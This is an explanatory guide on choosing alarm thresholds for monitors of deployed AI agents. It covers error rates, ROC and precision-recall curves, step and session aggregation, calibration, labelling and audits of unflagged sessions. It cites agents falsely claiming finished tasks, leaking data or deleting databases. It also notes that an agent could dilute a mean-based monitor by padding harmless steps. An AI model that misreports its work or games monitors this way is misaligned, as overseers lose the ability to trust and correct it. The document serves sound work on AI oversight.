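# Setting alarm thresholds for AI monitoring from past performance data

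## What a monitoring alarm does and how its mistakes are counted

Monitoring an AI system means checking what it does once it is in use, so that someone can step in when it goes wrong. Companies' AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own by running commands, editing files or sending messages, produce far more activity than people can read. An automatic monitor therefore checks the activity first and gives each piece a score, with higher scores for more suspicious activity. When a score passes a chosen value, called the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and a person or a program responds.

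A low threshold catches most failures (the events the alarm exists to catch, such as an agent taking an unauthorised action) but overwhelms reviewers with false alarms. Raising it reduces the false alarms but misses more failures. People usually choose a threshold by running the monitor on past cases with known outcomes and counting the failures each setting would have caught and the false alarms it would have raised.

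Most of the terms for counting these mistakes come from older fields such as weather forecasting and medical testing. AI monitoring has little settled vocabulary of its own. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the field's common terminology as "nascent". It defines monitoring as any type of measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation.

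### From logged activity to a response

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write code and logs the commands it runs, the files it opens, and perhaps the reasoning it writes out. The monitor gives each stretch of the log a monitor score, *s*. A fixed rule triggers the alarm if *s* > *t*, where *t* is the threshold. The response might be a message to a reviewer, a refusal, or a block on the agent's next action.

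Each step of monitoring takes resources. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, use the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Storing every model call and reasoning step becomes impractical, automatic real-time checks need more computing power, and someone who knows the field still has to judge whatever the checks flag. In cybersecurity, they note, analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones.

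The response also depends on how soon the alarm comes. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, assigns it a category and a severity level, and alerts a team to investigate. An alarm raised after the interaction ends can limit damage or lead to a fix, but it can't stop the action itself.

One common kind of monitor is a classifier, a model that engineers train on labelled examples to tell harmful activity from harmless activity. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made one by further training a small language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, to judge conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

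A probe is a much smaller model that reads the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of those numbers. The monitored model computes them anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports probes with error rates comparable to those of prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

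The third kind is a prompted language model, which reads the transcript along with an instruction describing what to look for. In the set-up that Kramár and colleagues tested, it answered only yes or no, so there was no threshold to adjust. An operator who wants a threshold has to ask the model for a number instead.

A score of any kind is not an alarm by itself. Gao (2026) notes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an operator deploys a score, an aggregation rule and a threshold together. The aggregation rule matters because a long session may contain hundreds of scored steps that must lead to one decision.

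The alarms described so far are for single cases, and each points to a particular session that someone can read. An operator can also set an alarm on a rate, such as the share of sessions that fail each week, which sounds when that share rises. This can reveal that an agent has got worse after an update even if no single session looks unusual. Two of the monitoring categories that Rao and colleagues propose fit this distinction reasonably well. "Functionality" covers whether a system continues to work as intended, which is largely about trends, while "security" covers attacks and misuse, where one case may be enough to matter.

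### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An alarm on single cases can turn out in four ways.

| | The case was a failure | The case was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounded | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP), a false alarm |
| No alarm | false negative (FN), a missed failure | true negative (TN) |

Four rates follow from the counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of failures that raise an alarm. It also goes by the name true-positive rate.
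- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are failures.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all cases that are failures. For an alarm in use, "all cases" means all the cases in deployment.

Recall is calculated only from failures and the false-positive rate only from harmless cases, so neither changes if failures become rarer but look the same as before. Precision does change, because its denominator is all alarms, which can include both failures and harmless cases. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* that the base rate is a property of the observed events, so it doesn't change when the monitor's threshold moves.

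Pic and colleagues, who work on weather forecasts, use "false alarm rate" for the false-positive rate. A reader could easily misread "a false alarm rate of 2%" as meaning that 2% of the alarms are false.

A false-positive rate should also be reported with the kind of harmless cases it was measured on, because the same monitor's rate can differ greatly between kinds. Kramár and colleagues built a monitor by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, a fixed prompt for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitor wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary harmless coding prompts, but 14% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous past breach.

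### An invented example

In this invented example, a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a week, of which 10 are failures. Its log holds 20,000 randomly sampled harmless sessions and 40 failures, and each session has one monitor score. The company tries three thresholds on the log.

| Threshold (invented data) | Failures caught, of 40 | False alarms, of 20,000 | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision within the log |
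|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 400 | 90% | 2% | 8.3% |
| Middle | 28 | 20 | 70% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High | 16 | 2 | 40% | 0.01% | 89% |

Each row gives one operating point, meaning the recall and false-positive rate that a given threshold produces. The two readings of "false alarm rate" differ widely at the low threshold, where 2% of harmless sessions raise an alarm but 92% of alarms (400 of 436) are false.

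Precision will be much lower in deployment than in the last column, because failures make up about 1 in 10,000 weekly sessions, compared with about 1 in 500 logged ones, a twentyfold difference. Recall and the false-positive rate are more likely to stay about the same, provided that new failures and new harmless sessions resemble the logged ones.

Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so recall and the false-positive rate can each only rise or stay the same. The number of false alarms added per extra failure caught varies widely. Going from the high threshold to the middle one catches 12 more failures and adds 18 false alarms, or 1.5 per extra failure. Going from the middle to the low one catches 8 more failures and adds 380 false alarms, or 47.5 per extra failure. This is typical of a decent monitor, because blatant failures score far above nearly all harmless sessions, while the remaining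 failures score about the same as harmless sessions that look a bit odd.

The same trade-off appears in real data. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. When the detector flagged the most suspicious 5% of runs, it caught 51% of the false claims. When it flagged 10%, it caught 72%, but half of the flagged runs were false alarms. Those figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim, and that precision was roughly 70% when 5% of runs were flagged. Doubling the number of flags raised recall by 21 points and lowered precision by about 20. A 7% base rate is also far more favorable than the invented company's, which is hundreds of times lower.

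### The curves, and the area under one of them

Three thresholds give three operating points. Sorting the logged sessions by score and lowering the threshold past one session at a time gives the rest. Plotting recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In the invented log, each failure that the threshold passes moves the curve up by 1/40, and each harmless session moves it right by 1/20,000. The curve never falls as it goes from the bottom left, where no session raises an alarm, to the top right, where every session does. If a monitor scored sessions at random, its curve would be close to the diagonal.

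The precision-recall curve is drawn from the same sorted list, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that for a fixed set of cases the ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information except at zero recall, and that if one monitor's curve lies on or above another's everywhere in one plot, the same holds in the other.

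The ROC and precision-recall plots look very different when failures are rare, though. All three of the invented company's thresholds sit in the leftmost 2% of the ROC plot, where the difference between 2 false alarms and 400 is barely visible. In the precision-recall plot, the same three points range from 89% precision down to 8.3%. The drawback is that the precision-recall curve depends on how common failures are, so a curve drawn from an enriched log holds only for that log's failure rate. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the ROC curve's shape doesn't depend on how common failures are, assuming the distribution of scores within each group stays the same.

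Raising the threshold usually improves precision over long stretches of the list of sessions, but raising it by a single session can reduce precision. At the middle threshold, the invented company has 28 failures among 48 alarms, a precision of 58.3%. Suppose that the next session down the list is harmless and the one after it is a failure. Lowering the threshold to include the harmless session gives 28 failures among 49 alarms, or 57.1%. Lowering it again to include the failure gives 29 among 50, or 58.0%. Raising the threshold from that point by one session, from 50 alarms to 49, therefore reduces precision from 58.0% to 57.1%.

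Lowering the threshold past a harmless session reduces precision and leaves recall unchanged, while lowering it past a failure raises both, so the raw curve has a sawtooth shape. The swings are largest at the strictest thresholds, where precision is calculated from only a few alarms. If the highest-scoring session in the log were harmless, the strictest threshold that raised any alarm would have a precision of zero.

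Joining distant points on the precision-recall plot with a straight line is a mistake because it can overstate the precision between them. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases. One threshold catches 5 positives with 5 false alarms (precision 50%), and another catches 10 with 30 (precision 25%). If false alarms increase evenly between the two, a threshold that catches 7 positives produces 15 false alarms, so its precision is 31.8%. A straight line would put it at 40%.

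People often boil the ROC curve down to the area beneath it, the AUROC. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting half. Gao writes it, for a random failure's score S⁺ and a random harmless case's score S⁻, as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

A monitor that ranks at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC is appealing because it can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but that makes it less useful to someone who has to choose one. Joining the invented company's three operating points and the two corners with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.95, which looks excellent. However, about 98% of that area lies at false-positive rates above 2%, where the company would get more false alarms than even its low threshold produces, so the part of the curve it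 might use contributes almost nothing to the AUROC.

The worse alarm can therefore have the higher AUROC. Davis and Goadrich construct two rankings of their 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases, the first with an AUROC of 0.813 and the second with 0.875. But the first places over half of the positives near the top of the list, and the area under its precision-recall curve is 0.514, against 0.038 for the second. An operator who could tolerate only a few false alarms should choose the first. This can happen only when the two ROC curves cross, so it helps to look at the curves before relying on the areas.

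### Two meanings of "calibration"

Writers on monitoring use "calibration" for two procedures. One is threshold calibration, which means choosing the threshold from data so that the alarm has known error rates. Cunningham and colleagues use the word this way when they set their classifiers' thresholds so that the system would refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Calibration in Gao's scheme likewise covers the rule that sets the threshold and the separate set of cases to which the operator applies that rule.

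Probability calibration means adjusting the scores so that they work as probabilities, so about 10% of the cases scored 10% are failures. Pic and colleagues give the exact condition, which is that among cases with the score *t*, the event must occur with probability *t*, for every value of *t* that the forecast takes. They also describe a standard method for this, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It goes through the cases in order of score, merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of events falls as the score rises, and replaces each score with the share of events in its group.

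A monitor can have either property without the other. If a monitor gave all of the invented company's weekly sessions a score of 0.01%, it would have perfect probability calibration, because 0.01% of them are failures, but no threshold could make it useful. If the company instead halved every score and the middle threshold, the alarm would still catch the same 28 failures with the same 20 false alarms, but the scores would lose any meaning they had as probabilities. Only the order of the scores matters for setting a threshold. Probability calibration matters when someone has to act on the score itself, such as a reviewer deciding which of two sessions flagged by different monitors to open first.

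## Decide what one alarm covers: a step, a session or a user

In the invented example, one case is one agent session. A case could instead be a single step, such as one command, or everything one user does in a week. Before choosing a threshold, the company has to decide what one alarm covers (the alarm unit), what counts as a failure, and when the monitor computes its score. If any of these changes, cases move between the cells of the four-outcome table, and the error rates measured for a threshold no longer apply.

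Changing which steps count as positive can change a monitor's results a great deal. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained monitors that read an agent's log as it grows and score the risk that the run will fail, meaning that the agent won't complete its task. They labelled a step positive if the run failed within the next *H* steps. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, 30% of steps were positive at *H* = 3, and the area under the monitor's precision-recall curve was 0.84. When they labelled every step of a failed run positive and retrained the monitor, using the same agent runs, the share rose to 80% and the area to 0.95.

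The planned response to an alarm usually determines the unit it should cover. If an alarm blocks a command, the natural unit is the step, because every wrongly blocked command disrupts work. If it sends a transcript to a reviewer, the unit is the session, because the reviewer opens the transcript once no matter how many steps scored high. If it suspends an account, the unit is the user.

### Scoring before an action, during a session or after it

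A monitor can prevent an action only if it computes its score before the action happens. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes two checks that do this for agents that decide when machines need maintenance. One tests a prediction of the machine's remaining life before the agent's language model runs. The other compares the urgency the agent proposes with the urgency a fixed policy would assign, before any work order goes out. Checks like these have to be fast, and they can't use the result of the action.

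A monitor that scores throughout a session can use the results of earlier steps and still stop later ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first step whose score crosses a fixed threshold. On wrong solutions to maths problems, the alarms came about halfway through on average. An alarm at that point would limit the damage from a long harmful task, but would often come too late if the second command deletes a database.

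Scoring after the session gives the monitor the whole transcript, including the outcome of every action. It can also produce a single score per session, so each session has only one chance to trigger a false alarm. But it comes too late to stop the actions it reviews, as does OpenAI's review of its coding agents.

A threshold set at one of these moments doesn't carry over to another. A finished transcript may contain an error message or a user complaint that didn't exist halfway through, so scores for finished transcripts will be distributed differently from scores for partial ones. To calibrate an alarm for use during sessions, the company has to replay its logs and score each step using only what was available at the time.

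Recall also doesn't measure how late the alarms come. One of the simpler detectors that Huang and colleagues tested measures how far a log departs from those of successful runs. On three of their four benchmarks, it flagged every failed run, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run remained by then.

### How false alarms accumulate over a session

Suppose a monitor scores every step, and each step of a harmless session has a probability *p* of raising a false alarm. A step stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. If the steps are independent, all *n* of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the session raises at least one false alarm with probability

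1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

*E-valuator* (2025) notes that verifier scores within a run generally depend on one another. For example, an agent doing legitimate security testing may look suspicious at every step. Gao gives limits on the session's false-alarm probability that hold whatever the dependence. It is at least *p*, the probability for a single step, because any step can trigger the alarm, and it equals *p* when the same sessions raise false alarms at every step. It is at most *np*, the sum of the steps' probabilities, or 1 if that sum is larger. It reaches *np* when no session raises more than one false alarm.

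| Steps in the session, at *p* = 5% | Lowest possible | If steps are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

Suppose the invented company's sessions have 50 steps each. Its middle threshold has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per session, or about 100 false alarms a week. If the company mistakenly chose a threshold with a rate of 0.1% per *step*, it would get between 100 and 5,000 false alarms a week, or about 4,900 if the steps were independent. More step-level data wouldn't narrow that range, because the number depends on how false alarms cluster within sessions.

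### Calibrating on each session's maximum

The company can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole sessions. A session triggers at least one alarm exactly when its highest step score passes the threshold. So the company takes the highest score from each harmless session in its log and sets the threshold so that only the acceptable share of these scores lies above it. In the invented log, each session's one score is this maximum. The calculation needs no assumption about how steps within a session are related, because each session contributes one number.

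It assumes that future sessions resemble the logged ones, including in length. If each step has an independent 0.1% false-alarm rate, a 10-step session has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm and a 500-step session has a 39% chance. If the company's agents start taking on longer tasks, its false-positive rate per session will probably rise even if each step looks as harmless as before.

Huang and colleagues set their thresholds this way. They took the maximum score of each of *n* successful calibration runs, sorted the maxima from lowest to highest, and set the threshold just above the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable false-positive rate. For τ²-Bench, a set of dialogue tasks in which the agent uses tools, they had 718 successful calibration runs and an α of 10%, so the threshold was just above the 648th maximum. The table gives their results on new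 runs, for monitors trained with *H* = 3.

| Benchmark | Area under precision-recall curve | False-positive rate per run (target 10%) | Recall | Average share of a failed run left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 0.84 | 7.4% | 51% | 3.5% |
| τ²-Bench (dialogue with tools) | 0.70 | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| SkillsBench (coding) | 0.59 | 9.0% | 74% | 5.9% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 0.56 | 9.5% | 96% | 22.4% |

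WebArena had the best precision-recall curve of the benchmarks but the worst recall and the latest warnings. 30% of its steps are positive, compared with 7% to 9% on the other benchmarks, which raises its precision-recall score. Its runs also average only nine steps, which leaves little room for an early alarm. The last column counts a missed failure as zero warning.

Across all the values of *H* tested, the average false-positive rate per run ranged from about 7% to 13%. The rate on τ²-Bench was above 10% every time, but this is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks, because all the τ²-Bench monitors used the same split of the data. With 718 successful runs for calibration and 718 for testing, chance alone would typically move the result by about 1.6 percentage points.

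These rates are directly comparable only with rates that treat the final step the same way. Huang and colleagues ignore alarms raised there, both as catches and as false alarms, because nothing is left to stop. A company whose reviewers open every flagged session would have to count those alarms.

Coarse scores can make a threshold on each run's highest score useless. Huang and colleagues also trained 48 simplified monitors that could give only a limited number of scores. At the same 10% target, 25 of them raised no alarms on the test runs. Too many successful runs had reached the top score at some point, so the threshold had to go above it. The same could happen with a language model that rates each step from 0 to 10 and gives a 10 at least once in many harmless sessions.

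### When a monitor's decisions affect its later scores

Arunkumar and colleagues found a further reason to calibrate on whole runs. Their monitor reads overlapping windows of sensor data from a machine and checks each prediction of remaining life against the last few predictions it accepted. Remaining life shouldn't rise, and it shouldn't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the machine operates. The monitor leaves flagged predictions out of its history, so if the predictions have really shifted, it compares the following windows with outdated values and may flag them too.

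They first set the thresholds from individual window scores, aiming to flag 5% of harmless windows. On simulated jet engines, the monitor compared each prediction with the previous five and flagged 14.0% of harmless windows. It flagged at least a third of the windows for each engine in the worst-affected tenth. They then ran the monitor over complete harmless records, as it would run in use, and raised the thresholds until the average share of flagged windows met the target, which reduced the rate to 3.4%. When the monitor compared each prediction with the previous 30, the thresholds set from individual window scores already met the target, at 2.7%, and the second procedure left them unchanged.

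Some of the improvement may come from having more and better-matched data, because the window-based thresholds came from ten engines, while the correction used 50 more from the same group as the test engines. In simulated fleets that ran until the machines failed, the correction cut false alarms from 9.8% of windows to 3.3%, but raised the share of healthy windows on which a hidden attacker could trigger needless maintenance from 7.6% to 12.3%.

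The procedure needs at least 19 harmless records for a 5% target. As a safety margin, it adds one imaginary record in which every window raises an alarm, and with fewer than 19 real records, that record alone would push the average above 5%. The target applies to the average share of windows flagged, so a fleet in which every engine had 3% of its windows flagged would meet it, even though every engine had raised a false alarm. An operator who sends someone out at the first alarm should instead calibrate on the highest score in each record.

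### Other ways to combine the steps

The maximum responds to a single bad step, so it suits irreversible actions, but it can miss a failure spread over many slightly suspicious steps. Averages and repeated-hit rules have different weaknesses, as three more invented sessions of 50 steps show. In the first, which is harmless, one oddly worded command scores 0.5 and every other step scores 0.1. In the second, one command deletes a database and scores 0.95, and every other step scores 0.1. In the third, an agent gradually leaks data, and every step scores 0.3.

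| Session score (invented data) | Harmless | Deletes a database | Slow leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Mean of all steps | 0.108 | 0.117 | 0.30 |
| Highest mean of five consecutive steps | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Highest score that three consecutive steps all reach | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The maximum catches the deletion but ranks the leak below the harmless session. The mean catches the leak but barely separates the deletion from harmless work, and an agent could lower its mean further by adding harmless steps. The rolling mean separates all three here. However, two odd commands close together would give a harmless session a score of 0.26, almost the same as the deletion's.

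Requiring three hits in a row misses the deletion but greatly reduces false alarms. With *p* = 5% and 20 independent steps, the chance of three false hits in a row is about 0.2%, compared with 64.2% for at least one. The real reduction would be smaller because false alarms tend to cluster.

The same calibration method works for any of these rules. The company computes the highest value the rule reaches in each harmless session and sets the threshold from those values. It does this separately for each rule it uses, because a threshold calibrated for the maximum would be far too high for the mean.

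Two experiments are relevant to this choice, though neither compares these exact rules. Huang and colleagues compared a monitor that tracks the order of events with one that averages the text features of all steps so far. Tracking order improved the area under the precision-recall curve by about 6 points on WebArena and SkillsBench when the monitors had to warn of failure within three steps. When the warning window was 16 steps or more, averaging did as well or better, which fits the idea that averages suit slow failures.

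Schirmer and colleagues compared their single threshold with the method from *E-valuator*, which accumulates evidence over the steps and aims to limit false alarms over the whole run. On the maths problems, the monitors that accumulated evidence caught more wrong solutions but raised alarms much later.

### Counting repeated alarms, retries and users

If the unit is a session, ten alarms in the same session count once, as a false positive if the session was harmless or a true positive if it failed. Counting each alarm separately could let a few noisy sessions dominate the false-alarm count, or let a single easy failure inflate recall. The first alarm determines how early the warning came, and reviewers should handle later ones in the same review.

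Retries need a similar rule. If an agent may attempt a task up to ten times and a reviewer handles the task as a whole, one alarm covers the whole task, and the task's score is the highest from any attempt. Gao tested this with a 10% limit on false alarms and reset the threshold for each number of attempts. One monitor raised false alarms on 8.8% of tasks with one attempt and 20.0% with ten. The 8.8% comes from only 3 alarms in 34 tasks, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but a rate measured on single attempts can't be assumed to hold for ten.

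Some tasks include both harmless and harmful attempts. If the company labels the whole task a failure, an alarm on a harmless attempt counts as a catch even when the monitor missed the harmful one. Gao avoids this by scoring the two kinds of attempt separately, so one task can count towards both the false-positive rate and recall. A system that stops at its first alarm needs its own calibration because the later attempts never happen.

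Retries can also reduce reviewers' work. In *ConfGuard*, the urgency check rejected many of the agent's decisions even when nobody was attacking the system. When every rejection went straight to a person, people had to review 46% of the decisions made without an attack. Letting the agent retry once reduced this share to 8%, but raised the success rate of attacks on the sensors from 8% to 12%. Arunkumar and colleagues traced the increase to the retry, which pushed the agent to follow the policy even when the sensor data behind it was false. Rejected actions and cases sent to a person therefore need separate counts.

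If one alarm covers a user, false alarms accumulate over sessions as well as steps. Suppose the invented company has 5,000 users who each run 20 sessions a week. At the middle threshold, where the false alarm rate is 0.1% per session, about 2% of users, or 99 people, would have at least one false alarm each week if sessions were independent. In practice, the alarms would probably fall repeatedly on fewer people, such as security staff whose ordinary work resembles an attack. A user-level alarm can combine weak signs of misuse from many sessions, but it needs a fixed period, such as a week, because otherwise the chance of a false alarm would keep growing for as long as someone used the system.

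## Build a labelled record from past logs

To calibrate a threshold for whole sessions, the invented company needs a record that gives every session a monitor score and a label of "failure" or "harmless". The scores are easy to produce, but the labels are harder because people mostly read sessions already flagged as suspicious.

### Freeze the monitor and rescore old sessions

Scores stored with old logs may come from several versions of the monitor, and a threshold set on that mixture wouldn't have known error rates for any of them. The company should therefore freeze one version, including its model, prompt and aggregation rule, and rerun every logged session through it. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), which calibrates filters for phishing emails, follows this order: train the scorer, validate it, freeze it, calibrate it on separate legitimate emails, and only then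 deploy it. Its procedure after any update is to freeze the new version and calibrate again on freshly collected emails.

Even a small change to a detector can alter the record. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested rule-based detectors on agents that solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes gave wrong answers. One detector checked whether the agent went on to use the wrong value. For one model, it returned no verdict on 56 of 155 errors. Extending its rules reduced this to 6 of the same 155.

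Rescoring the same session may not give the same score either. When Adeniji and colleagues ran one model twice on 432 questions, with identical settings and random sampling turned off, 34 answers changed between right and wrong. Those were an agent's answers, but a monitor built on a language model could vary in the same way. The company should save its new scores and score a few hundred sessions twice to see how many cross a threshold between runs.

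### Write a labelling rule and measure agreement

It may be unclear whether "unauthorised action" covers an agent trying a forbidden command that the system blocks, or reading a file outside its project without changing anything. A written rule should settle such cases with examples and allow an "unclear" label. Labellers shouldn't see the monitor's score. In the first review by Adeniji and colleagues, the reviewer could see the automatic labels and confirmed all of them in one step for 67 of 90 logs, which probably inflated the agreement.

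Two people should label a share of the sessions independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading when failures are rare, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two of the invented company's reviewers label the same 200 sessions. Both call 4 sessions failures and 186 harmless. They disagree on the other 10, and each reviewer calls 5 of those failures. They agree on 95% of sessions, but each calls 4.5% of sessions failures, so chance alone would produce 91.4% agreement, and kappa is only 0.42. They agree on 4 of the 14 sessions that at least one of them calls a failure.

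Adeniji and colleagues found a similar gap. Their detector for whether an agent had double-checked the calculator matched the reviewer on 83% of logs, with a kappa of 0.29. Two other people, who saw no automatic labels, agreed with each other on 30 of 40 logs, also with a kappa of 0.29.

Such disagreements can change recall a great deal. The same two people judged another detector, which looked for agents that silently replaced a wrong calculator value. Its recall was 50% by the first person's labels and 71% by the second's. In most of the cases the detector missed according to the first person, the agent had rerun the calculation, which the written definition excluded. Without those cases, recall by the first person's labels was 83%.

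A third person can settle disagreements, but the record should keep the original labels. If settling a disagreement changes the labelling rule, someone has to check the earlier sessions against the new version.

### Keep adding failures that come to light later

A customer may discover a deleted file weeks after the session, so recall for recent weeks will look too high until the late reports arrive. For each failure, the record should therefore include the session's date, the date someone found the failure, and how they found it. It should also include an incident number, because one incident can cause many failed sessions.

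Users' behaviour can hint at a failure before anyone complains. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that, in the agent sessions it examined, users repeated their request in their next message after 51.5% of failed turns, compared with 12.6% of successful ones. Of 107 sessions, 55 were flagged by at least one of the study's checks, but only 6 by its check of the agent's execution log. These flags aren't confirmed failures, but they suggest that a record built from execution logs alone could miss many problems.

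Waiting for failures to surface still finds only some of them, as prostate cancer screening shows. In a Finnish trial reported in *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test*, the first round of blood tests led to 584 diagnoses, and another 129 cancers surfaced before the second round. Counting both groups, a cut-off of 3 ng/ml had a recall of 94.4%. Of the 17,890 men below the cut-off, 40 (0.2%) had a cancer that surfaced in that time. But *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites another trial in which biopsies found cancer in 17% of men below the same level. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the trials enrolled different men and biopsies can find cancers that might never cause symptoms. Even so, the 94.4% is a share of known cancers only, so the true recall was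 probably lower.

### Why past alarms overstate recall

Suppose the invented company had reviewed only the sessions that scored above its middle threshold. It would know of the 28 failures there and none of the 12 below, so its recall at that threshold would appear to be 100% (28 of 28) instead of 70% (28 of 40). At the high threshold, recall would appear to be 57% (16 of 28) instead of 40% (16 of 40). Reviewing alarms from an older monitor would cause a subtler version of the same error, because failures that neither monitor can detect would never enter the log.

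Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. An earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial.

In medicine, the corresponding error is verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects who gets the definitive examination. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer.

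| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Had cancer on biopsy | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But doctors had biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans. Scaling the results for the normal-scan and abnormal-scan groups up to all patients in each group gives 67 of 117 cancers caught, or 57%. The false-positive rate improves, from 42% to 9%, because patients with abnormal scans were overrepresented among those biopsied.

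When reviewers find few missed cases, one more or one fewer can greatly change the result of this correction, which Begg and Greenes developed in 1983. If 2 rather than 5 of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found cancer, the corrected recall would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of cervical cancer testing that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

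The correction also assumes that only the test result affected who was examined, which is false if user complaints also prompt reviews. If the invented company's true recall at the middle threshold is 70%, about 3 failures a week go unflagged among roughly 99,900 unflagged sessions. Suppose users complain about one in three unflagged failures and one in 10,000 unflagged harmless sessions. Reviewers would then receive about 11 complaints a week, one of them about a failure. Treating those 11 sessions as a random sample of unflagged sessions would give a failure rate of 9% and an estimate of about 9,000 missed failures a week instead of 3.

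*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) gives the general relation. For cases that look the same to the model, the odds of failure among those reviewed equal the odds among all of them multiplied by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the chance that a failure gets reviewed and *b* is the chance that a harmless case does. In the complaints example, *a*/*b* is about 3,300.

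Their study of heart patients suggests that this selection can reverse a model's ranking. They trained three models to predict, from an electrocardiogram, which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Among patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive heart test, the models' AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.77. Among untested patients, their AUROC for predicting a serious heart event within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than chance. Part of the drop may come from measuring a different outcome. But when an electrocardiogram looks normal, doctors tend to order the test because something else worries them, such as symptoms, so a model trained on tested patients can learn to treat a normal reading as a danger sign. A monitor trained on complaints could likewise learn to treat harmless-looking sessions as dangerous.

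De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard statistical corrections for biased samples often fail when past decisions determine which cases get labelled, even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming, among other things, that every kind of case has some chance of receiving a label. A company that reviews only alarms gives unflagged sessions no such chance, so it has to read some of those too.

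Selection can also affect the harmless half of the record. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed-harmless cases aren't a random sample, since some come from analysts' reviews and others from customers' confirmations. The invented company avoids this by sampling its 20,000 harmless sessions at random, but if nobody has read most of them, some could be unnoticed failures. At a rate of one failure in 10,000 sessions, the sample would contain about two. Two mislabelled sessions hardly matter at the low threshold, which has 400 false alarms, but at the high threshold both supposed false alarms could be real failures. The company should read every session labelled harmless that scores above a threshold it is considering.

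### Audit unflagged sessions at random

Suppose the company randomly selects 2,000 unflagged sessions at the middle threshold, and reviewers find no failures among them. If a share *q* of all unflagged sessions were failures, the chance of finding none in *n* reviews would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *FOMO* (2021), a study of searches for legal evidence, uses the same bound: if a topic doesn't appear in 100,000 documents, its share is unlikely to exceed about 0.003%.

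For 2,000 reviews, the bound is 0.15%, which would allow about 150 missed failures a week. The alarm catches 7, so recall could be as low as 7 out of 157, or about 4%.

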